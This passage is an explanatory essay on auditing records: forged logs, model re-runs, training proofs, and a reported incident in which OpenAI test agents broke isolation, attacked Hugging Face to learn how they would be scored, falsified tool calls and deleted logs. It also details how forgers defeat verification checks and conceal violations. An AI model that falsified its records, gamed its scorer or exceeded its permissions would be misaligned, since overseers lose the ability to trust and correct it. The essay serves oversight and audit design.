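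Faking the times is even easier and doesn't require a language model. A short program can measure how Osei's genuine reviews are spread over the week and draw invented times from the same pattern, leaving gaps for lunch breaks and public holidays. If WoSign had spread its false dates over the working days of December in this way, there would have been no Sunday cluster.

Fabricated logs used to be detected partly because it is hard to keep records consistent by hand. Suppose a forger invents 100 reviews, and each has to agree with eight other records inside the lender, such as the file's access log, the calendar and the payroll. The forger then has 800 details to get right. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. But an AI agent can check its work against the same records and correct the mistakes it finds. If that reduces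 the error rate to 1 in 10,000, the forgery has a 92 per cent chance of containing no contradictions.

Before handing over the log, the forger can run any test that uses only the lender's own data and revise the log until it passes. An auditor can therefore expect roughly the following results from the tests against a careful forger who controls the lender's systems.

| Test | What the forger has to do | Still useful? |
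|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | Ask a model for variety | No |
| Working patterns | Copy the genuine distribution of times | Only with outside records of who was working |
| Order against date | Rebuild the database in the right order | Only against an older copy held elsewhere |
| Features that did not yet exist | Use the March format and check every name and version | Sometimes, if the forger misses one |
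| Paired records | Invent the partner as well | Yes, if somebody else holds the partner |
| Clock drift | Measure the drift and add it | Only if the forger lacks the outside clock's records |
| Traces held by others | Persuade or break into the other party | Yes |

Unplanned patterns in genuine records may help expose a forgery until the forger finds them. WoSign told Mozilla that it generated its serial numbers at random and supplied the code. That code could make the first of the 32 characters any of 15 values, from 1 to F, but in the company's recent certificates it was always between 1 and 6. The code would produce 20 such numbers in a row with probability (6/15)²⁰, about 1 in 90 million, so WoSign can't have been using it as supplied. Mozilla never found the reason, but it used the pattern to recognise that StartCom's certificates were made with WoSign's software. Someone forging a certificate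 with the supplied code would probably have got the first character wrong. However, a forger who has the genuine records can use a program to find such patterns and then reproduce them.

Auditors might respond by keeping their tests secret. When somebody in the 2016 discussion asked for concrete ways to detect backdating, Markham joked that Mozilla could not be expected to give away all its secrets. But secret tests are harder for others to check. Mozilla had published its evidence on the zlbaba.com pair, which let Ayer point out that the keys did not match. An accused lender needs the same chance to show that a migration or a faulty clock explains the finding. The auditor can keep the tests private until the lender has handed over its log, then disclose them all before reaching a conclusion.

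The auditor is safer relying on records that the forger can't alter, and collecting them before the lender knows which entries are in question. For the loan entry, the auditor could ask the mail provider for its delivery records for the whole of March, and ask a sample of applicants for their refusal letters with the original email headers. If the applicant's letter went out at 14:01 and called the decision automatic, it contradicts a review at 14:02, however well the log is written. If the letter went out at 14:10 and mentions a review by a named officer, someone at the lender was at least claiming a review that afternoon, six months before the audit.

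## Can re-running a model expose an invented record?

Some entries in the lender's log record what an AI system wrote, not what a person did. Suppose a language model drafted a short explanation of each refusal, and the log contains one it supposedly wrote on 3 March. The auditor can't repeat Osei's review, but can run the same model on the same input and compare its output with the logged explanation. A forged explanation passes this test only if it matches the model's output.

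### Why a seed makes the output repeatable

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It gives every token it knows a score, and software then picks one with the help of random numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that most current software adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*

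Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers matter. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers.

Suppose the explanation so far reads "refused because of the applicant's", and the temperature is 1. With invented figures, the next choice might look like this:

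| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| debts | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| address | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Suppose the software picks the word "address". An auditor who re-runs the same model with the same input, seed and temperature should get the same totals and the same word. If the log contains "debts" instead, somebody may have replaced an embarrassing reason with a respectable one.

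The match is rarely perfect, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because it rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers for each score, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is handling in the same batch. In some models the other requests also affect which part of the network processes a token.

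These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied, and after one different token the rest of the text may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who gave the model Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times. The software always took the highest-scoring token, without using random numbers, and still produced 80 different outputs. They also showed that software can remove most of this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, but only while the hardware and the rest of the setup stay the same.

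### Scoring the divergence

An auditor who demanded identical text would therefore reject honest logs. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have picked:

*δ* = *z*(auditor's token) − *z*(logged token)

In the example, *δ* is 0 if the logged word is "address" and 1.0 if it is "debts". If rounding tips a near-tie the other way, *δ* is close to 0. The auditor's copy of the model chooses each token based on the logged text before it, so one early difference doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. The copy can also process the whole text in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. The auditor limits the effect of extreme values, averages *δ* over many tokens, and compares the average with those from runs known to be genuine.

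Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine setups. Some setups used the claimed model and settings but ran on different chips or software. Others differed from the claim in one respect, such as a different seed or temperature, or weights compressed from 16 bits each to 4 to save money.

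Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit compression within 300 tokens with an AUC (a score for telling two groups apart, where 1 is perfect) above 0.999. Compressing only the model's working memory was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest baseline included several types of chip, but it could when the checker used the same chip and software as the operator.

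The wrong-seed test is the closest of these to an invented explanation, because the text comes from the right model but not from the run that the log describes. For the two smaller models, the method usually detected the wrong seed within a few hundred tokens. A loan explanation may have only 60 tokens, so the auditor would get a clearer answer by pooling many explanations. The pooled result applies to the group as a whole, and one edited word among thousands could easily have too little effect on the average to notice, so the auditor should also look at the largest individual values of *δ*.

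To make the check possible, the lender must have logged:

- the complete input, including any hidden instructions
- the exact version of the model and the number format it ran in
- the seed, the temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens
- the sampling software, and preferably the type of chip

Someone must also have kept the model's weights. If the lender rents a model whose maker keeps the weights private, only the maker can run the test. A cryptographic proof could in principle show, without revealing the weights, that a model produced a text, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, the proof for a 200-token explanation would take about six days.

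### Right model, wrong month

Re-running can expose text that the model did not produce, but it cannot show when the model produced it. In September the lender could load the March version of the model, enter the applicant's details and the recorded settings, and date the result 3 March. Every token would match in the auditor's re-run, because the calculation doesn't depend on the date. The model would have written the same text in March, but the claim that it did so would be false. To rule this out, the auditor needs a hash of the explanation, held since March by somebody outside the lender.

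The lender could also try different seeds until the model gives an acceptable reason. If one seed in 50 produces such a reason, this will take about 50 tries. The lender can then log that seed, and the check will pass. A rule fixed in advance prevents this, for example by requiring the software to compute the seed from the loan number. The input needs the same protection, because a lender could add "do not mention the address" to the instructions and log the new version as the original.

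Some systems log a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations beside each output. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression and works without a shared seed. But it is much less useful against a forger. The lender could write any explanation it liked, run the text through the genuine model, and record the fingerprints. These would match perfectly on a re-run, because they show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it.

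### Recomputing a training run

An auditor may also have to check how a developer made a model. Suppose the lender says it trained its loan-scoring model without the files of customers who had objected, and offers the training transcript as evidence.

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In the simplest method, each step takes a batch of examples, calculates which change in the weights would reduce the model's errors on them (the gradient), and moves the weights a little way in that direction:

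*Wₜ₊₁* = *Wₜ* − *η* · *G*(*Wₜ*, *Bₜ*)

*Wₜ* stands for the weights at step *t*, *Bₜ* for the batch, *G* for the gradient and *η* for the step size. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. An auditor who has one checkpoint and the batches that followed it can repeat the steps and check whether they produce the next checkpoint.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure. Their main concern was theft, and they wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had done the work of training a disputed model. The trainer keeps regular checkpoints, a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The verifier then does the following:

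1. It tests whether the starting weights look random. If training began from an existing model, it asks for that model's own proof.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each selected move and repeats the training steps.
4. It accepts the move if its own weights end up within a set distance of the recorded ones.

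The verifier needs that tolerance because of the same rounding differences that affect a model's output. It checks the largest moves because honest training tends to make small ones, so a big jump may mark where someone joined two unrelated runs. Jia and colleagues also suggest having the proof timestamped or publishing it in a public ledger, so that a thief can't claim to have had it first.

### How forged transcripts passed

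A forger starts with the finished model and works backwards to a plausible training history. Researchers soon found ways to do this. Zhang and colleagues placed invented checkpoints so close together that each gap was smaller than the verifier's tolerance, and altered the training examples so that they barely moved the weights. A verifier who repeated the steps would end up within that tolerance of the next checkpoint.

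Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included the method's inventors, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a generous tolerance. The verifier sets both and could tighten them. But the team then produced forgeries that took less computation and worked under a range of settings. They traced the weakness to the tolerance, which nobody knew how to set precisely, and to the rule for choosing what to check. A forger who knows that the verifier will check the largest moves can control which moves those are. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) still described the problem as unfixed in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*.

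A forger can also keep the genuine checkpoints and falsify the record of the training data. They replace a batch with different examples that produce almost the same gradient, and blame the remaining difference on rounding. The lender could use this method to remove the objecting customers from the transcript while leaving their influence in the model.

These data forgeries look weaker since Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They measured the rounding differences that arise when training steps are honestly repeated on the same and different chips, then ran the published attacks on the same models. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in two common number formats and about 100 times in a third, less precise format, so a verifier who has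 measured the honest differences would notice the forgery.

Replacing one example is easier to hide. In the least precise format, swapping one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than ordinary rounding error. The test is therefore weakest at checking whether the lender used one particular customer's file. All the models tested were also small, with fewer than six million parameters.

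A verifier also has trouble choosing a tolerance for hardware it doesn't have. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, a verifier sets the limit at 10⁻⁸ after measuring differences on its own chip. A genuine transcript from another type of chip can differ by 10⁻⁶ and would fail. A verifier with the original hardware and software can require an exact match if it turns off the features that vary the order of additions. Baluta and colleagues had argued that verifiers should require an exact match, since computers are deterministic, but a verifier often won't have the original hardware and software.

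### Has the model just seen this data?

Repeating training is expensive, so a verifier can usually afford to do it for only part of a run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheaper sign to look for. A model does slightly better than usual on examples it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they calculate

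*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on data kept out of training − error on *d*

If the transcript is genuine, *M* should on average be highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on *d*. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern because no model learned from the data just before it.

The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000, and simulated several forgeries:

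- **Joining two runs.** The transcript begins with one run and switches to the end of another, whose earlier data stay hidden. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the data before it.
- **Smoothing the join.** The forger fills the gap with averages of the two models. The jump disappears, but the invented checkpoints fail the memory test.
- **Leaving out data.** The trainer claims more data than it used. The missing examples look like data the model has never seen, and the test flagged even small omissions as suspicious.
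- **Adding data.** The trainer uses extra data and doesn't report them. The memory test can't detect this, since the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. If the additions are concentrated in one part of the run, the weights move unusually far there, and the verifier can repeat that part.

The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training when they use 1 per cent of the training data. That is little enough to test every checkpoint and save the more demanding recomputation for suspicious places.

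The lender claims that it did not use certain files, so hidden additions matter most, and these tests detect them least well. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. The tests could also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, if it needed only small changes to the weights. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data by trying tasks. Developers now use this method heavily for language models.

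*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) confirms the weakness against small changes. The researchers took 100 cases in which a language model was almost undecided between two answers, and adjusted its training to make it choose the second. They succeeded in 86 per cent of cases with no checks, and in the same share when they had to pass a version of the 2023 memory test. A distance test modelled on proof of learning stopped every attempt when it checked each step separately, but none when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

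### Who picks the steps to check?

Two systems from 2026 lock the record before anyone chooses which parts to check, so a trainer can't be honest only in the parts that will be checked. The systems differ in who chooses.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, put a sealed program on the trainer's own machine. At the start it records hashes of the starting weights and of the code for one training step. For every step after that:

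1. It records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state (the extra numbers that the training method carries from step to step).
2. The trainer's software performs the step.
3. The program records fingerprints of the results.
4. It hashes all of this together with the previous record and a secret value, and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
5. If the number is at most 0.01, the program repeats the step and compares the results.

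The trainer can't know whether the program will check a step until the results are on record. The records form a signed hash chain, with a new key for each record. An outside verifier needs to check only the chain and the evidence from the repeated steps, without training anything. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

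In tests with false data spread evenly over the run, the system detected any amount large enough to matter with near certainty. Detection is less likely when the false data is concentrated in a few steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, and a check always exposes a false step, a trainer who falsifies *k* steps escapes with probability 0.99*ᵏ*. The chance of escaping is under 1 per cent for 500 false steps, 37 per cent for 100, and 99 per cent for a trainer who needs only one.

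The scheme also assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate the sealed program, even though it runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and obscure the program's code to make tampering and imitation difficult. For stronger protection, they propose cryptographic proofs that the program ran correctly, though these would make the scheme slower. The verifier must also count abandoned runs as failures, because otherwise a trainer could start again whenever a check landed on a false step.

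OVIG, Su and colleagues' system, leaves the choice to a public source of randomness and the checking to other people. They designed it for a company that pays an outside provider to adapt an existing model:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the starting model and the data, along with the seeds, the order of the data, the settings and the tolerance.
2. The provider trains the model and keeps a checkpoint every *s* steps.
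3. After training, it publishes a hash that commits to all the checkpoints, and another for the finished model.
4. A new beacon or blockchain value then determines which intervals the provider must open.
5. A committee repeats the training in those intervals and votes on the result.

The committee compares gradients instead of weights. It calculates how the next batch would change its own weights at the end of the interval, and does the same for the provider's. It rejects the interval if the results differ by more than those of honest runs on various chips, plus a safety margin. In the test that defeated the 2023 memory check, Su and colleagues pushed the training as far as OVIG's tolerance allowed but changed none of the 100 answers. Honest runs failed at most 1.1 per cent of the time, when the researchers used a tolerance measured on one dataset to check training on another.

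The researchers calculated that OVIG would increase computation by 14.3 per cent for a run of a million steps, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart and 5 per cent of the intervals checked. These checkpoints would take up about 46.5 gibibytes, compared with 90.6 tebibytes for checkpoints at every step.

| | Training Witnesses | OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | Starting weights and training code | Starting model, data, seeds, order, settings and tolerance |
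| Committed later | Data and results, at every step | Checkpoints, after training |
| Who picks the checks | A sealed program on the trainer's machine | Public randomness, after the checkpoints are fixed |
| Who repeats the training | The trainer's machine | A committee |
| Share checked in the cost figures | 1 per cent of steps | 5 per cent of intervals |
| Added cost | Up to 19 per cent more time | 14.3 per cent more computation |

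A dishonest provider can still escape detection because OVIG checks only a sample of the run. In the million-step run, the committee opens 25 of the 500 intervals. A provider that cheats in one interval has a 95 per cent chance of escaping, and one that cheats in 20 has a chance of about 35 per cent. The system therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails the check. This may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but not a lender that stands to lose far more if its use of customers' files is discovered.

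OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that whoever measured the tolerance did so honestly. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's state. The committee has to see the data, which may be a problem if the data are customers' loan files.

### Fixing the data and the seed first

After training, a forger knows the finished weights and can adjust the starting weights, the data, the order of the data and the intermediate checkpoints to fit them. As with a forged log, the forger can keep revising this transcript until it passes the auditor's tests, and a stricter test only makes the search longer.

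A trainer that commits to the starting weights, data, order and settings before training can't search in this way, because it doesn't yet know where training will end. Those choices determine the result, apart from rounding. To deceive the auditor, the trainer would have to depart from them during the run, and random checks can expose that. Without the commitment, an auditor can check only whether the transcript is a possible history of the model, not whether it is the real one. For this reason, Fang and colleagues suggested commitments as a promising fix after breaking the 2021 method.

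Choi and colleagues build one into the training by calculating the seed from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d₁*) ‖ H(*d₂*) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

The terms *d₁* to *dₐ* are the training examples, and *r* is a short random number that lets the developer run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the lender later removes one customer's file from the list, the hash, the starting weights and the entire data order all change, so the saved checkpoints would no longer match the new run. The lender therefore can't make up a false dataset to fit a finished model.

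This seed shows that the trainer chose the data before training began, but it doesn't show the date. To show the date, the lender has to send the hash to an outside party. The lender should also register every planned run, including those it abandons, so that it can't choose between two datasets later.

Even an early commitment covers only what the lender declares. The hash of a dataset doesn't show where the files came from or whether the customers agreed. The lender could also have started with a model already trained on the forbidden files. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what the starting weights contain and leave the verifier to inspect them. If the starting model came from an earlier project, the auditor needs that model's history too.

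The auditor also has to connect the transcript to the model that scored the loans. In September the lender could train a new model from scratch, leave out every customer who objected, and hand over the transcript of that training. Every step in it would be genuine, but the new model would not have scored any loans in March. The auditor could prove the switch only if somebody outside the lender had kept a hash of the model used in March.

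## How far could outside investigators trust an AI company's transcripts?

Outside investigators often have to work with whatever records a company has kept and agrees to show them. Three researchers did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They had almost none of the outside evidence that the lender's auditor has been looking for.

In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents for hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score the test.

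For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the report points out every cut that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

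### What OpenAI handed over

The investigators had two main sources. One was about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The other was a copy of the agents' message board, which OpenAI collected on 20 July. The agents had cut each file into many pieces, so the board's more than 70,000 messages and files took up 1.2 million entries.

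OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching its own systems. It found the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The second set was every transcript of the test from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The second rule is better for an investigator because it doesn't depend on the company's idea of what an intrusion looks like.

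The investigators could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they couldn't run the searches themselves. They also couldn't use the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so they couldn't re-run it to see whether it would produce the recorded text. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

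The transcripts available to METR also stopped on 13 July. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. It thinks it unlikely that the board was significantly changed, but it had no transcripts from the days when changes would have been easiest.

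OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But no hardware or outside signature backed the company's statement about its own records.

### Rebuilding the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI stated that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance because it asked its computer for the date or received a fresh web response with a time on it. Between two such moments, it spread the steps evenly. If the agent saw the time *tₐ* at step *a* and *t_b* at step *b*, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

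*t_k* = *tₐ* + (*t_b* − *tₐ*) · (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agent saw a clock time of 14:00 at step 200 and 14:20 at step 240. The formula estimates that step 210 happened at 14:05. But if step 205 was a download that took 15 minutes, step 210 happened at about 14:16, and the estimate is 11 minutes early.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and times within a cluster are easiest to estimate.

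The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to check METR's times. METR's were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions at which an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which fell between such moments.

Ten good results are reassuring, but a sizeable minority of the other time estimates could still be bad. If 26 per cent of all the estimates were badly wrong, ten random picks would still all look fine about one time in 20. METR expects some estimates to be hours off, especially near the start or end of a transcript. One apparent falsification seemed to have happened well before the message board existed. The investigators suspect a misordered transcript, a bad time estimate or a false alarm.

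OpenAI supplied the 20 exact times, so the test shows that the estimates agree with OpenAI's clock. The times in web responses are more independent because outside servers set them, but the investigators also got them from OpenAI's transcripts. Errors of a few minutes matter little in an account of a five-day incident.

### Tracing messages to test for gaps

The investigators used the message board to look for missing transcripts. An agent, or a program that an agent had started, wrote each message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the action behind each one. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's writer.

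| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the transcript broke off before the message appeared, or a reset of the agent's machine had wiped that part of the record. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but held only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. The loss from resets, calculated separately from their number and length, was 3 to 4 per cent, which is consistent with those figures. Because the sample contained only 100 messages, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent.

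The same test had given a much worse result for the first 285 transcripts. In that sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages about the attack, succeeded with 25 per cent of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

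METR had warned in its draft that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited it back to see the larger set. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A reader could not have worked out from the first 285 transcripts how many others existed.

Tracing can also expose some deliberate omissions. If OpenAI had withheld one agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have remained on the board with no matching transcript. To hide the agent completely, OpenAI would also have had to delete those messages and other agents' replies. It could in principle have done so, because it held both the transcripts and the board's records. Cutting a passage in which the agent posted nothing would have been easier, and tracing would not have revealed it.

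The test provides little evidence about agents that never used the board. The investigators also found agents sharing files through outside services, though their searches suggested this was a small part of the total.

The agents chose their own names on the board, so a name alone was weak evidence of who wrote a message. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted public keys there and signed a total of 429 messages. The signatures show which messages were signed with the same key. But the agents posted their keys on the same unprotected board as their messages, so only the transcripts could connect a key to a particular agent.

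### False entries in genuine transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls, which showed a command that the agent hadn't run or a result that the command hadn't produced. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They expected the scoring software to read the transcripts and check how they had solved the task, but OpenAI's version didn't check this.

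Some agents also edited or deleted log files on their own machines. This didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different route. The falsified tool calls ended up in the transcripts because the false information was already in what the recorder received. A hash chain would have protected transcript entries from later changes, including the false entries, as it did when Dai and colleagues rigged a coding harness.

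Recording an agent's actions outside its environment protects the records better. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on cheating in 20 small coding tasks, in which the agents had four tools and no network access. All their actions were recorded outside the sealed environment, where the agents couldn't reach the records. That is far easier to arrange for a small experiment than for tens of thousands of agents with access to shared systems.

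METR gives several reasons for thinking that nobody falsified transcripts on a large scale:

- Every falsified call it found was a small test and easy to spot.
- It looked for subtler cases, and for agents that falsified many calls to achieve something, and found none.
- Preparing to falsify a call left visible steps in the transcript.
- Small tests are a long way from tampering that removes all trace of itself. If agents had got that far, the investigators would expect to find some cases in between.

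The last reason is the strongest, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a perfect forgery. It relies on the assumption that the agents improved their methods gradually and left evidence of the earlier stages, as they did with the methods the investigators did find. But it doesn't apply to the company, because an employee who edited a transcript in August wouldn't have left half-finished attempts on the agents' message board.

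Critics of the investigation reply that nobody can prove that OpenAI supplied every relevant transcript, that every entry is unchanged, or that each displayed command is the one that ran. They want a program outside the agents' control to sign each record as it is written and chain it to the previous one. METR concedes much of this and says several times that it cannot rule out tampering it didn't see.

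The two sides disagree mainly about how much proof an investigation needs. Tracing 93 of 100 messages is good evidence against large accidental gaps and the careless omission of whole transcripts. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate falsification. Unless somebody outside OpenAI kept hashes from July, nobody can now show that a transcript handed over in August is the one OpenAI recorded during the attack.

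### AI models as readers

The investigators read only a small part of the material themselves and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also missed some falsified tool calls, including those of the agent that had started the message board, so the 7 per cent figure is probably too low.

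METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, raise the same doubt, asking how investigators could know that their AI was telling the truth about the others. Part of the answer is to have the AI produce results that a person can check. If it reports that a certain action wrote a certain message, someone can check that point in the transcript. A report that it found no deception is harder to check because it doesn't point to a specific place in the transcript.

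monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose placing independent evaluators inside AI developers to test their safety claims, including whether monitoring covers every internal use of the models. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. Evaluators who are already there when an incident begins could also take hashes of the transcripts that day, which investigators who arrive weeks later cannot do.

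### Looking for missing records

The lender has no message board to compare with its log, but its auditor has other ways to find gaps.

The simplest check for missing entries is a sequence number. If entry 4,117 is followed by 4,119, an entry may be missing, or the software may have reserved 4,118 for an entry it never finished, as databases sometimes do. Deleting the newest entries leaves no gap, and neither does an event that never received a number. An operator can also hide a gap by renumbering the whole log, unless somebody outside holds an earlier log head.

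A heartbeat is an entry that the software writes at regular intervals even when nothing else happens. At one a minute, a full day's log has 1,440 heartbeats. If the lender's log for 3 March has only 1,397, the auditor knows that 43 are missing and can see when the gaps occurred. Heartbeats would have helped at OpenAI, where some transcripts ended while the agent was apparently still running. If each heartbeat also includes the number of entries in the log so far, the auditor can detect deletions between two heartbeats. The lender can invent heartbeats as easily as other entries, so an outside service should receive them as they are made.

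Counts from another source can reveal gaps in a log that looks orderly. Suppose the company that supplies the lender's AI model billed the lender for 2,310 requests on 3 March, but the log contains only 2,240. The other 70 may be tests, or requests that the software repeated after an error without saving the first attempt. The auditor should find out how large the difference is on ordinary days before drawing conclusions. If it is usually about 70, the lender could delete one awkward request without anyone noticing. Network records of how much data passed between the two companies have the same weakness, because they show only totals, not the content of individual requests.

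Investigators can best check a company's transcripts against a record that the other party to an action made and, ideally, signed. In the July attack, that party was Hugging Face. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Hugging Face also reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. Although OpenAI could have altered its transcripts, it could not have altered Hugging Face's account of when the attack ended.

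For loans, the auditor could get a list of 400 refusal letters from the mail provider and look for each refusal in the lender's log. If 372 are there, the log is about 93 per cent complete for refusals that led to a letter. The estimate will be too high if the same fault keeps refusals out of both records. For example, a crash that prevents the software from logging a refusal may also prevent it from sending the letter.

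### How many records to check

An auditor who can't check every record can draw a random sample. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for rogue certificates. If a share *p* of the records is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* = 3 per cent and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of bad records | Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
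|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 29 |
| 3 per cent | 95 per cent | 99 |
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 2,995 |

A sample of 100 records can reveal widespread fabrication even in a log of a million, because the size of the log hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it. But if a log of 10,000 entries contains one false review, a sample of 100 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. A clean sample would therefore give the auditor almost no information about the loan entry of 3 March.

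The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the effective value of *p* falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one drops from 95 to 78 per cent. If the forgeries pass every test the auditor has, the auditor will find none, however large the sample.

Sampling can mislead when bad records are concentrated in one place. Suppose the lender has 50 branches and only one invents reviews. An auditor who picks two branches at random and checks 50 records in each has a 4 per cent chance of picking that one. Drawing 100 records at random from all the branches together would be better.

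A sample also can't include records missing from the list it is drawn from. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a way to prove that nobody manipulated a random draw, but states that finding omitted records requires outside evidence. If the operator can't produce a record that the draw selects, the auditor should count that as a failure. Otherwise the operator could claim that the worst records were lost.

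Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If each draw has a 95 per cent chance of exposing the lender, and the lender secretly makes five draws and shows only the best, the chance of exposure falls to 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If each draw has a 10 per cent chance, it falls to 1 in 100,000. The system limits each registered name to one attempt, but an operator might obtain other names and keys.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

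The sampling formula treats the bad records as fixed before the auditor arrives. But an AI agent or an employee who expects an audit may respond by following the rules or by hiding violations better. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that decides whether to take an unauthorised action and how much effort to spend concealing it, for example by rewriting its command history.

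In a simplified version, the agent gains *g* from a violation and pays *c* to conceal it. The developer audits with probability *q*. An audit finds the violation with probability *d*, and the agent then suffers a penalty *S*. The violation is worth, on average,

*g* − *c* − *q* · *d* · *S*

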